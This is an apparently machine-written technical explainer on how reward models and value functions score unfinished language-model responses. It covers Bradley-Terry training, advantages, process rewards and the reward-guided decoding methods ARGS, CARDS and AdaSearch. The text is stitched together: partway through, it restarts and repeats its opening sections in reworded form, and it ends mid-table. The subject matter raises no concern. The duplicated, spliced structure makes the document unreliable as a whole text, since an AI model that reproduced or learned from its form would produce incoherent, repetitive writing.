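# Scoring unfinished text: outcome reward models, value functions and process rewards

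## What a score for an unfinished response can mean

A large language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often pair it with a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. An outcome reward model gives a single score to a complete response. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists what this score may represent, including the correctness of the final answer, human preference, or a quality specific to the task.

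Search and training methods often need a score before a response is finished. A system that drafts sixteen solutions in parallel could save much of its computation by abandoning the bad ones after a few lines. A training procedure could make better use of a failed proof if it had a score for the line where the proof went wrong. Both need a score for a prefix, which is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. Several different quantities could reasonably serve as that score, and a method built for one can easily end up using another.

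### How an outcome reward model learns

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a model to score solutions to mathematics problems when a program can check the answers. A language model generates solutions, and the program compares each final answer with the reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The scoring model learns to predict this score from the problem and the solution. Its prediction can then replace the comparison when no reference answer is available.

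Most writing tasks have no reference answer, so developers collect comparisons instead. An annotator, either a person or another language model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls reward models of this kind the most common. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The model then assumes

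P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Scores of 2 and 1 give the preferred response a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability and loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. As Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, standard training uses the model's output at the final token and discards the outputs at earlier tokens, so the loss by itself does not determine the score of a prefix.

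### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Before deciding what a prefix's score should be, we need a description of writing that includes prefixes. One comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding what it does. It is called a Markov decision process, and it consists of a series of states, an action taken in each, and a rule for which state comes next. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) applies this to text. The state s is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action a is the next token, which the generator (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) draws from its probabilities π(a | s). The next state, written sa, is the old prefix with the new token added to the end. Every token gets a reward of zero except the marker that ends the response, which gets R, the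 reward for the whole response.

A coarser description treats the entire response as a single action that earns its reward at once. Reinforcement learning calls this a bandit problem. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe in *From r to Q* that developers usually fit the reward model as if each response were a single action, then optimise the generator token by token. A bandit problem has no prefixes, so fitting a reward model this way doesn't define what it should return for a prefix.

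The token-level description does give an account, through three definitions.

V(s) = E[ R | s ]

Q(s, a) = E[ R | s, then a ]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The value function V is the expected final reward when the generator completes the prefix s. It averages over the completions the generator might write, though one could use the best completion instead. The action value Q is the same expectation with the next token fixed. The advantage A is how much better or worse that token is than the generator's average choice at that point. These definitions don't discount later rewards, so when R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V is the probability of success. R can define success in any way. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the same formula with R = 1 for a safe response, so V is the probability that the finished text will be safe.

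For text, Q turns out to be superfluous. In any decision process the action value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of whichever state comes next. Here there is only one state that can come next, since appending a token to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix, and the immediate reward is zero. So for every token before the last

Q(s, a) = 0 + V(sa) = V(sa), and therefore A(s, a) = V(sa) − V(s).

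A single function on prefixes thus gives all three quantities. For the token that ends the response, R replaces V(sa). The advantages along a whole response sum to R − V(x), the final reward minus the reward expected from the prompt alone, because the intermediate values cancel. Each token's advantage is therefore its share of that difference.

The shortcut of treating Q of a token as V of the longer prefix fails in two common situations. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where trainers usually add a penalty for straying from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues write out the resulting reward, in which each token carries its own term, β log π_ref(a | s), where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Q of a token is then V of the longer prefix plus that term. The second is a generator that acts on something outside the text. In a footnote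 to *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) say that their formula for the advantage depends on the deterministic transition. Plain text generation meets this condition because the next state is just the prefix with the new token added. A language model that calls tools or browses the web may not, because the next state includes whatever the tool or the page returns. For agents of this kind, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a second model to predict where each candidate action would lead, so that the result can be valued.

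### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the generator has split the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. So far it has written "17 × 24 = 340 + ". It writes the correct next token, "68", with probability 0.9 and "64" with probability 0.1. It then adds the two numbers correctly in either case. The reward is 1 for an answer of 408 and 0 for anything else.

After "68" the answer is certain to be 408, so the value of that longer prefix is 1. After "64" the answer is certain to be 404, so the value is 0. Before the token the value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The advantage of "68" is then 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, and the advantage of "64" is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The advantage of "68" is small because the generator writes it nine times in ten anyway. Weighted by how often each token occurs, the two advantages sum to zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9). This is true in any state, because an advantage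 is a difference from the average. The tokens that come after "68", the equals sign and the 408, are correct and necessary, but their advantage is exactly 0 because the outcome was already certain. Kazemnejad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated the chance of success before and after each step of model-written solutions to competition problems. Most steps changed it little or not at all.

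### Soundness, expected reward and contribution

"The score" of the prefix ending in "64" could mean whether the text so far is sound, the final reward to expect, or the contribution of the last token. Here the text is unsound because 17 × 4 is 68, the expected reward is 0, and the last token contributes −0.9. All three look bad, so people come to treat them as one thing. They stop agreeing when the generator changes, as the table shows by keeping the text fixed and varying only the generator that finishes it.

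| Generator | Value before the token | Value after "68" | Value after "64" | Advantage of "68" | Advantage of "64" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "68" nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Writes "68" five times in ten | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Writes "68" nine times in ten and repairs half of its wrong "64"s | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.45 |

Every row has the same sound prefix and the same two continuations, one sound and one false, but the expected rewards and advantages differ from row to row. In the last row, a prefix that contains a plain error still leads to success half the time.

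Zhang, Yao and colleagues give an example with real models in *V0* (2026). The problem asks for the smallest distance from z to 1 + i, where z is a complex number for which z − 4/z is purely imaginary. Models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters begin in practically the same way. Both write z = x + yi, set the real part of z − 4/z to zero and correctly conclude that z lies either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2. The larger model then treats the rest as a geometry problem and gets the answer, while the smaller one switches to trigonometric substitution and goes wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues put the value of the shared opening near 1 for the larger model and near 0 for the smaller. They are arguing against the idea that a value function doesn't need to know which model is writing because the text already shows how able that model is. One problem is thin evidence of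 how often that idea fails, but it shows that the idea can fail, since the opening is equally correct in both cases.

An expected reward is therefore fully defined only for a specific generator. Nikulkov explains that when a reward model is trained to predict the final score from a prefix, its prediction is relative to whatever process writes the continuation. That process is at first the source of the training responses, then the generator itself once reinforcement learning is under way. He warns that the result is "not intrinsic prefix quality". The target also moves during training because the generator keeps changing slightly.

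Soundness has no such dependence, which is its main attraction. But it applies only where text can be true or false (a half-written condolence letter has no soundness in this sense), and it may not be what one wants to measure. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a right answer, so a score meant to raise final accuracy should not simply mark each step for correctness. In contrast, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that judging the current step and forecasting eventual success are different jobs, and that a process reward model, which scores each step of a response, should do only the first. *SCAN* (2025) explains how the two get mixed up in practice. Many developers label a step by having a model complete the solution from there several times and counting the right answers.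 These labels measure the completing model's chance of success, so a correct step gets a poor label if that model is weak.

Papers use "process reward" to mean different things. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given the text up to that step, which is a value. Setlur and colleagues want process rewards to measure progress, the change in that probability, which is an advantage. A third paper uses the term for the soundness of a step. Readers therefore have to look at the labels a model was trained on to find out which of the three it has learned.

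Measuring contribution requires credit assignment, which means working out which tokens or steps caused the final result. The advantage is one way to do this, but it depends on a choice that is easy to overlook: what to compare the action with. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, defines credit as a contrast between the action taken and a declared reference action, with a declared continuation policy after both. The credit for the token "64" therefore depends on the reference: it is 0 − 1 = −1 compared with "68", and −0.9 compared with what the generator would write on average, which includes the occasional "64".

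### Choosing, stopping and training

Methods put prefix scores to three uses, and an error that is harmless in one can be ruinous in another.

A search procedure may choose among candidates before the text is finished. In beam search, for instance, a program keeps a fixed number of prefixes, extends each in several ways, scores the results and keeps only the best. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) notes that decoding methods of this family often score partial responses with reward models built for complete ones. The program needs only a ranking to choose. If "68" scores above "64", the choice is the same whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 7 and 3. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) judge that the order of competing prefixes within one problem often matters more than whether the scores are accurate as probabilities.

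The best way to rank prefixes can depend on what the search does next. Hariri and colleagues show that the value V, for a stated continuation policy, is the best possible score when the search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. Setlur and colleagues consider a search that still has steps to go. In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix, and another raises it by 0.20 from a less promising one. A beam that holds two prefixes and ranks them by value keeps the harmful step and drops the prefix where progress was being made. I see no contradiction between these results, because a prefix's value under plain sampling may differ from its value under a search that keeps choosing among continuations.

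## What a score for an unfinished response can mean

A large language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often pair it with a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score for quality. An outcome reward model gives a complete response a single score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists what this score may represent, including the correctness of the final answer, human preference, or a task-specific quality.

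Search and training methods often need a score before a response is finished. A system that drafts sixteen solutions in parallel could avoid much of its computation by abandoning the bad ones after a few lines. A training procedure could make better use of a failed proof if it had a score for the line where the proof went wrong. Both need a score for a prefix, meaning the prompt together with the part of the response written so far. Several different quantities could reasonably serve as that score, and a method designed for one can easily end up using another.

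### How an outcome reward model learns

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to train a model to score mathematics solutions when a program can check the answers. The method samples solutions from a language model, labels each one 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and trains the scoring model to predict that label from the problem and the solution. The prediction can then be used when no reference answer is available.

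Most writing tasks have no reference answer, so developers collect comparisons instead. An annotator, either a person or another language model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls reward models of this kind the most common. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The model then assumes

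P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the preferred response a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that standard training uses the model's output at the final token and discards its outputs at earlier tokens, so the loss by itself does not determine the score of a prefix.

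### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

To define a score for a prefix, we need a description of writing that includes prefixes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding what it does, describes tasks as a Markov decision process, which has a series of states, an action in each, and a rule for which state comes next. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes text generation this way. The state s is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action a is the next token, which the generator (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) draws from its probabilities π(a | s). The next state, written sa, is the prefix with that token added. Every token earns a reward of zero except the marker that ends the response, which earns R, the reward for the whole response.

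A coarser description, known in reinforcement learning as a bandit problem, treats the entire response as a single action that the generator takes and is rewarded for at once. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe in *From r to Q* that the usual training pipeline uses both this description and the token-by-token one. Developers fit the reward model as if responses were single actions, then optimise the generator token by token. The bandit description doesn't include prefixes, so it doesn't specify what a reward model fitted that way should return for one.

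The token-level description does give an account, through three definitions.

V(s) = E[ R | s ]

Q(s, a) = E[ R | s, then a ]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V, the value function, is the expected final reward when the generator completes the prefix s. It averages over the completions the generator might write, though one could use the best completion instead. Q, the action value, is the same expectation once the next token is chosen. A, the advantage, measures how much better or worse that token is than what the generator would do on average at that point. These definitions don't discount later rewards, so when R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V is the probability of success. R can define success in different ways. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the same formula with R = 1 for a safe response, so V is the probability that the finished text will be safe.

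For text, Q turns out to be superfluous. In any undiscounted decision process the action value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of whichever state comes next. Here only one state can come next, since appending a token to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix, and the immediate reward is zero. So for every token before the last

Q(s, a) = 0 + V(sa) = V(sa), and therefore A(s, a) = V(sa) − V(s).

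A single function on prefixes thus gives all three quantities. For the token that ends the response, R replaces V(sa). Summing the advantages over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves R − V(x), the final reward minus the reward expected from the prompt alone.

The shortcut of treating Q of a token as V of the longer prefix fails in two common situations. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where trainers usually add a penalty for straying from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the resulting reward includes a term for each token, β log π′(a | s), where π′ is the reference model and β sets the strength. Q of a token is then V of the longer prefix plus that term. The second is when the generator acts on something outside the text. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *VinePPO* that their formula for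 the advantage depends on the deterministic transition. That transition isn't guaranteed when a language model calls tools or browses the web, because the next state includes whatever the tool or page returns. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), which studies agents in a text environment, a second model predicts where each candidate action would lead so that the value function can score the result, a step that plain text generation doesn't need.

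### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the generator has split the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 and written "17 × 24 = 340 + ". The next token should be "68". The generator writes "68" with probability 0.9 and "64" with probability 0.1, then adds the two numbers correctly in either case. The reward is 1 for an answer of 408 and 0 for anything else.

The answer is certain to be 408 after "68" and 404 after "64", so the values of those longer prefixes are 1 and 0. Before the token is written, the value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The advantage of "68" is therefore 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, and the advantage of "64" is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The advantage of "68" is small because the generator already had a 90% chance of writing it. Weighted by how often each token occurs, the two advantages sum to zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9). This is true in any state, because an advantage is the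 difference between the value after a particular token and the average value over all possible tokens.

The equals sign and the 408 that follow "68" are correct and necessary, but they have an advantage of exactly 0 because the outcome was already certain. Real solutions are somewhat similar. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success before and after each step of model-written solutions to competition problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all.

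### Soundness, expected reward and contribution

"The score" of the prefix ending in "64" could mean whether the text so far is sound (it is not, since 17 × 4 is 68), the expected final reward (0), or the contribution of the last token (−0.9). These three diverge when the generator changes, but they are easy to confuse here because all of them look bad. The table keeps the text fixed and varies only the generator that finishes it.

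| Generator | Value before the token | Value after "68" | Value after "64" | Advantage of "68" | Advantage of "64" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "68" nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Writes "68" five times in ten | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Writes "68" nine times in ten and repairs half of its wrong "64"s | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.45 |

Every row has the same sound prefix, the same sound continuation and the same false continuation, but the expected rewards and advantages differ. In the last row, responses that continue from a prefix containing a plain error still succeed half the time.

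Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, give an example with real models, which are asked for the smallest distance, to the nearest whole number, from 1 + i to a complex number z for which z − 4/z is purely imaginary. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion begin in practically the same way. Both set the real part of z − 4/z to zero and correctly conclude that z lies either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2. The larger model then treats the rest as geometry and gets the right answer, while the smaller one switches to a trigonometric substitution and goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues put the value of the shared opening near 1 for the larger model and near 0 for the smaller. They are arguing against the view that a value function can ignore which model is writing because the text already reveals how able that model is. The example shows that this view can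 be wrong, though a single problem is little evidence of how often.

An expected reward for an unfinished response depends on which generator will finish it, so the generator has to be specified. Nikulkov makes this point about reward models that predict the final score from a prefix. Their predictions depend on what writes the continuation. At first this is the source of the training responses, and once reinforcement learning is under way it is the generator being trained. He warns that the result is "not intrinsic prefix quality". The target also changes during training, because each update changes the generator that will finish the text.

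Soundness has no such dependence, which is its main attraction. But it applies only to text that can be true or false (a half-written condolence letter is neither), and it may not be what one wants to measure. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a right answer, so a score meant to raise final accuracy should not simply mark each step for correctness. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues instead that judging the current step and forecasting eventual success are different tasks, and that a process reward model, which scores each step of a response, should only do the first. *SCAN* (2025) explains how the two get mixed up in practice. Developers often label a step by having a model complete the solution from there several times and checking the answers. These labels measure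 that model's chance of success, so a correct step gets a poor label if the model is weak.

"Process reward" can mean a step's soundness, expected reward or contribution. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given the text up to that step, which is a value. Setlur and colleagues want process rewards to measure progress, the change in that probability, which is an advantage. Readers have to check the training labels to find out which of these a given model has learned.

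Measuring a token's contribution requires credit assignment, which means working out which tokens or steps caused the final result. The advantage is one way to do this, but it depends on a choice of reference that is easy to overlook. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, defines credit as a contrast between the action taken and a stated reference action, with a stated way of continuing after both. Compared with "68", the token "64" gets a credit of 0 − 1 = −1. Compared with the average of what the generator would write, which includes an occasional "64", it gets −0.9. Both values are correct because they use different references.

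### Choosing, stopping and training

Methods put prefix scores to three uses, and an error that is harmless in one can be ruinous in another.

A search procedure may choose among candidates while it is still writing them. Beam search, for instance, keeps a fixed number of prefixes, extends each in several ways, scores the results and keeps only the best. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) notes that reward models built for complete responses can misguide such searches when they score partial ones. The choice requires only a ranking. If "68" scores above "64", the choice is the same whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 7 and 3. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, judge that the order of competing prefixes within one problem often matters more than whether the scores are accurate as probabilities.

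The best score for ranking prefixes depends on what the search does next. According to Hariri and colleagues, the value V, for a stated way of continuing, is the best possible score when the search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. Setlur and colleagues consider a search that still has steps to go. In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix, and another raises it by 0.20 from a less promising one. A beam search that keeps the two highest-value candidates retains the harmful step and drops the prefix from which the other step made progress. The two positions are compatible because a prefix's value under plain sampling can differ from its value under a search that continues to select among prefixes.

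Stopping weak candidates early requires a threshold score below which giving up is worth it. The threshold has to mean the same thing for every prompt, and a Bradley-Terry score doesn't guarantee this, since adding 100 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Zhang and colleagues met the same difficulty when training their value model. They used a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of problems, one that a given generator had solved and one that it had failed, and proved that adding the same amount to all of that generator's scores doesn't change the training signal. To get usable probabilities, they added a second loss that penalises wrong absolute values.

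Stopping a response is also irreversible. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) derives a bound on the probability of discarding the best candidate, which falls exponentially once the gap between that candidate's expected partial score and the others' outweighs the noise in the scores. This is reassuring when candidates already differ, but much less so near the start of a response, where their true values may be close together. Hariri and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which pruning is safe only if a failed check implies that every possible continuation fails. Finding an error in the text does not meet this standard, because the generator may still correct it. For the generator in the table that repairs half of its mistakes, rejecting the response as soon as "64" appears gives up an even chance of a right answer.

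Training the generator requires accurate differences between values. The standard update, the policy gradient, raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to its advantage, which is a small difference between two values that are often both large. Suppose that, for the original generator, a learned value function returns 0.95 before the token, 0.93 after "68" and 0.10 after "64". No estimate is off by more than 0.10, the two tokens are ranked correctly, and a threshold of 0.5 would keep "68" and drop "64". But the estimated advantage of "68" is −0.02, while the true advantage is +0.1, so the update makes the correct token less likely each time the generator writes it.

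The damage is smaller than it sounds, for a reason that Han and Hu give for whole responses and that also applies to single tokens. Subtracting the same quantity, which they call a baseline, from the score of every alternative does not change the average gradient. The value before the token is such a baseline, so an error in it adds noise without changing the average direction. In the example, the rare samples of "64", with an estimated advantage of −0.85, more than undo the harm. An error in the gap between the two continuations, here 0.83 instead of the true 1, does change the average gradient. If the value function had scored "64" above "68", more sampling would have taught the generator the wrong sum more reliably.

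## Using a complete-response reward model on prefixes as it stands

The simplest way to score a prefix is to run an ordinary outcome reward model on it as if it were a complete response. This requires no new training or labels, and any public reward model can be used. The same reward model can also steer many generators, whereas a value function needs retraining when the generator changes. This approach can also add relatively little computation. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model one twentieth the size of the generator, Llama-2-7B, adds about 47% to the computation when it scores ten candidates for every token. Generating ten complete responses and keeping the best (best-of-N) adds 900%.

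A reward model trained on complete responses may also give useful scores to prefixes, because much of what annotators reward or punish appears early. A rude reply is often rude from its first sentence, and a reply that agrees to help with a burglary usually does so at once. A model that has learned to give such replies low scores should often do so even when they are unfinished.

### ARGS: scoring every candidate token

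Reward-guided decoding steers a fixed generator by scoring candidate continuations as the generator writes. In 2024, Khanov and colleagues proposed a simple version called ARGS, which does the following at each position:

1. It takes the k tokens with the highest probability under the generator.
2. It appends each of them to the prefix, which gives k longer prefixes.
3. It runs the reward model on each longer prefix.
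4. It adds the weighted result to the token's log-probability.
5. It keeps the token with the highest total, or samples one using the totals, and moves to the next position.

In symbols,

score(a) = log π(a | s) + w · r(sa),

where r(sa) is the reward model's output on the prefix s with token a added, and w sets how strongly the reward counts.

In the earlier 17 × 24 example, suppose a weaker generator writes the wrong "64" with probability 0.6 and the right "68" with probability 0.4. Their log-probabilities are −0.51 and −0.92, so "64" ranks first without the reward model. If the reward model returns 0.5 for the prefix ending in "64" and 1.2 for the one ending in "68", and w is 1.5, the totals are 0.24 and 0.88, and ARGS writes "68".

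Rashid and colleagues compared ARGS with the same generators unguided and with best-of-N using ten samples. The first three rows give average scores from a reward model for complete responses. The last row gives BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Task and generator | Unguided | ARGS | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 ± 0.28 | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 2.2 ± 0.19 |
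| Helpful and harmless dialogue, Llama-2-7B | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 |
| General instructions, Zephyr-7B | −0.18 ± 0.12 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
| English to German, Gemma-2B | 31.7 ± 3.6 | 29.4 ± 3.4 | not tested |

ARGS scored higher than the unguided generator on the first three tasks, but only the summarisation gain is clearly larger than the statistical error. Those three comparisons also change both the guidance and the decoding method, because ARGS took the highest-scoring token each time while the unguided generator sampled. In the translation test, both took their top token, and ARGS scored 2.3 points lower, a difference well within the statistical error. Best-of-N, which uses the reward model only on complete responses, did better than ARGS in every test that included it. These generators are now several years old, so the table is best read as an early record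 of the method.

### CARDS: scoring only where a segment ends

In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) agree that reward models built for complete responses do poorly on arbitrary fragments, but argue that they stay accurate on prefixes that end with a complete unit of meaning. Their method, CARDS, scores only those prefixes.

It finds them from the generator's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy:

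H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over all tokens a.

Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and grows as the probability spreads out. It tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and high at the first token of the next one. CARDS therefore ends a segment just before any position where the entropy reaches a threshold. For Llama-7B the threshold was 3.0, about the entropy of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. CARDS also limits segment length, for example to 32 tokens.

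The reward model then scores the prefix with the new segment included. If the score r reaches a target τ, the program keeps the segment. If r is below τ, the program keeps the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/b) and otherwise has the generator write another. With b = 0.7, the value used in the experiments, the program keeps the segment 37% of the time when the score is 0.7 below the target. The target rises as the response gets longer.

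This saves many reward model calls. For a 128-token response with 40 candidates per token, ARGS runs the reward model 5,120 times. CARDS with Llama-7B ran it about 39 times, though it called the generator more often. It finished 100 responses in 76 minutes, while ARGS took 239.

Li and colleagues tested accuracy on incomplete text with HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between two replies in conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary Llama-7B reward model was about as accurate at segment ends as on complete responses, and its accuracy at segment ends was higher than that of two rival schemes with fixed-length segments. They found the same pattern with a different reward model on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. Scores at segment ends also correlated strongly with the scores of the complete responses, and the correlation was stronger for longer prefixes.

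The rival schemes differ in how they compute rewards as well as how they cut the text, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the cut. A simpler test, which ended segments at full stops instead of using the entropy rule, comes closer. GPT-4 rated the full-stop responses 7.80 out of ten, against 7.66 for the entropy rule, though the generator had to run 55% more often. Full stops seem to work about as well, and the entropy rule mainly saves computation.

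Li and colleagues go further and suggest that at segment ends the reward model approximates the generator's value function. But they also report that longer prefixes of generated responses score higher on average, which is why the CARDS target rises, and this counts against their suggestion. Averaged over responses from the same generator, a value function gives the same expected final reward after ten tokens as after a hundred, because increases and decreases along the way cancel out. The scores must therefore depend on length as well as on any forecast of the final reward. This does no harm when a search compares prefixes of equal length, but it would distort comparisons between short and long prefixes.

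The measured effect on finished responses depends on which model scores them. With Mistral-7B as the generator, the average score from the reward model that did the steering rose from 5.05 unguided to 8.85 with ARGS and 12.49 with CARDS. Under a second reward model, the unguided responses scored 6.05, those from CARDS 6.14 and those from ARGS only 2.05. With Llama-7B, the gains held up better under the second model, whose average score rose from 1.58 unguided to 2.94 with ARGS and 3.89 with CARDS. Li and colleagues caution that the two reward models have slightly different preferences. GPT-4 rated both methods above the unguided Mistral-7B, at 7.57 and 7.65 against 7.05. Steering with prefix scores does seem to produce text that an outside judge prefers, but with Mistral-7B most of the measured gain in reward was specific to the model that did the steering.

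### AdaSearch: fixed blocks and early choices

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* introduces AdaSearch, which writes a response in fixed-length blocks rather than splitting it at semantic boundaries. It samples several candidates for each block and keeps the one whose prefix scores highest. The preferred schedule draws most of its samples in the early blocks, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates for four blocks instead of 3 for each. For dialogue, the scorer is a DeBERTa model with 0.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human preference data. The paper calls this scorer a process reward model but doesn't describe any step labels for it.

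To justify scoring blocks this way, the paper compares partial and final scores for responses by Llama-3.1-8B to 50 prompts from HH-RLHF. It uses Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line, and Kendall's τ, which measures how often the two sets of scores put a pair of items in the same order. Both rise steadily with each block, partly because each longer prefix contains more of the final response. The correlation after the first block is the most informative about whether early selection can work.

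The search results are stronger evidence that the scores of opening blocks are not just noise. On HH-RLHF with Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSearch won 78.0% of comparisons against the unguided generator, and best-of-N won 68.7% with the same computation. A beam-search version won 82.2% when it used most of its computation early, 78.5% when it spread it evenly and 75.3% when it used most of it late. If the early scores were noise, shifting computation to the opening should have made the results worse. But harmlessness is a favourable case, because the first few words often settle whether a response refuses a dangerous request.

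### Why the training leaves prefix scores free

These results are in tension with a theorem by Rashid and colleagues, which shows that a reward model trained on complete responses with the Bradley-Terry loss may give a prefix any score. Their short proof starts with a scoring function r that minimizes the loss.

1. Each term of the loss depends only on the scores of two complete responses, which finish with an end marker.
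2. For every prefix s without that marker, choose any number v(s).
3. Define a new function r′ that equals r on complete responses and v on prefixes.
4. Every term of the loss is the same for r′ as for r, so r′ also makes the loss as small as it can be.

Since v could be anything, minimising the loss does not determine the prefix scores. Rashid and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting unknowns and equations. They write the score of a prefix as a running total with one reward per token. Training fixes the totals for complete responses only, which leaves far more unknowns than equations. More data or cleaner labels would not help, because the extra comparisons would also be between complete responses. The argument does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, and it applies equally to a model that learns to predict whether a solution is correct from the final token alone.

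Their example is a reward model whose running total stays at zero until the last token, then jumps to the full reward. It ranks complete responses perfectly. In the arithmetic example, it returns 0 for both the prefix ending in "68" and the one ending in "64". ARGS therefore adds the same amount to both log-probabilities, so "64" stays ahead. ARGS runs the reward model at every step, but until the last token it writes what the generator would have written alone.

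The reward model can also distort when ARGS stops. The end marker is the only candidate that produces a complete response, so it is the only one with a trained score, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the overall level of such scores. ARGS will favour stopping as soon as the end marker is among the candidates if this model's complete responses score around +5, and will favour continuing if they score around −5.

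A zero score only wastes computation. The theorem also allows a reward model that scores "64" above "68" and so leads the generator to make the error.

### Untrained outputs and cut-off answers

The theorem concerns what could happen. Two features of real reward models give reasons to expect trouble in practice.

Most current reward models are decoder-only transformers, which produce an output at every token, though training uses only the last output. The same layer turns the model's internal state into a score at every position, but the loss doesn't train the states at earlier positions to encode an evaluation of the text.

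Even a model that handles the prefix well may score it as a finished answer that stops too soon, because all its training examples were finished. Suppose someone asks how to repair a punctured tyre, and a response begins by listing the tools. The list is a good start but useless as a complete answer, so the model may give it a low score. A search that relies on such scores would favour responses that immediately give something resembling an answer. This would also explain why Li and colleagues saw scores rise with length, since a longer prefix is less obviously cut off.

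### How unmodified models perform halfway through

Nikulkov measured the problem on six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and one Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. He trained each as an ordinary reward model on 90% of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested it on the rest. For each test pair, he checked whether the preferred response scored higher, first at the final token and then at the middle one.

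| Reward model | Accuracy at the final token | Accuracy at the middle token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% |
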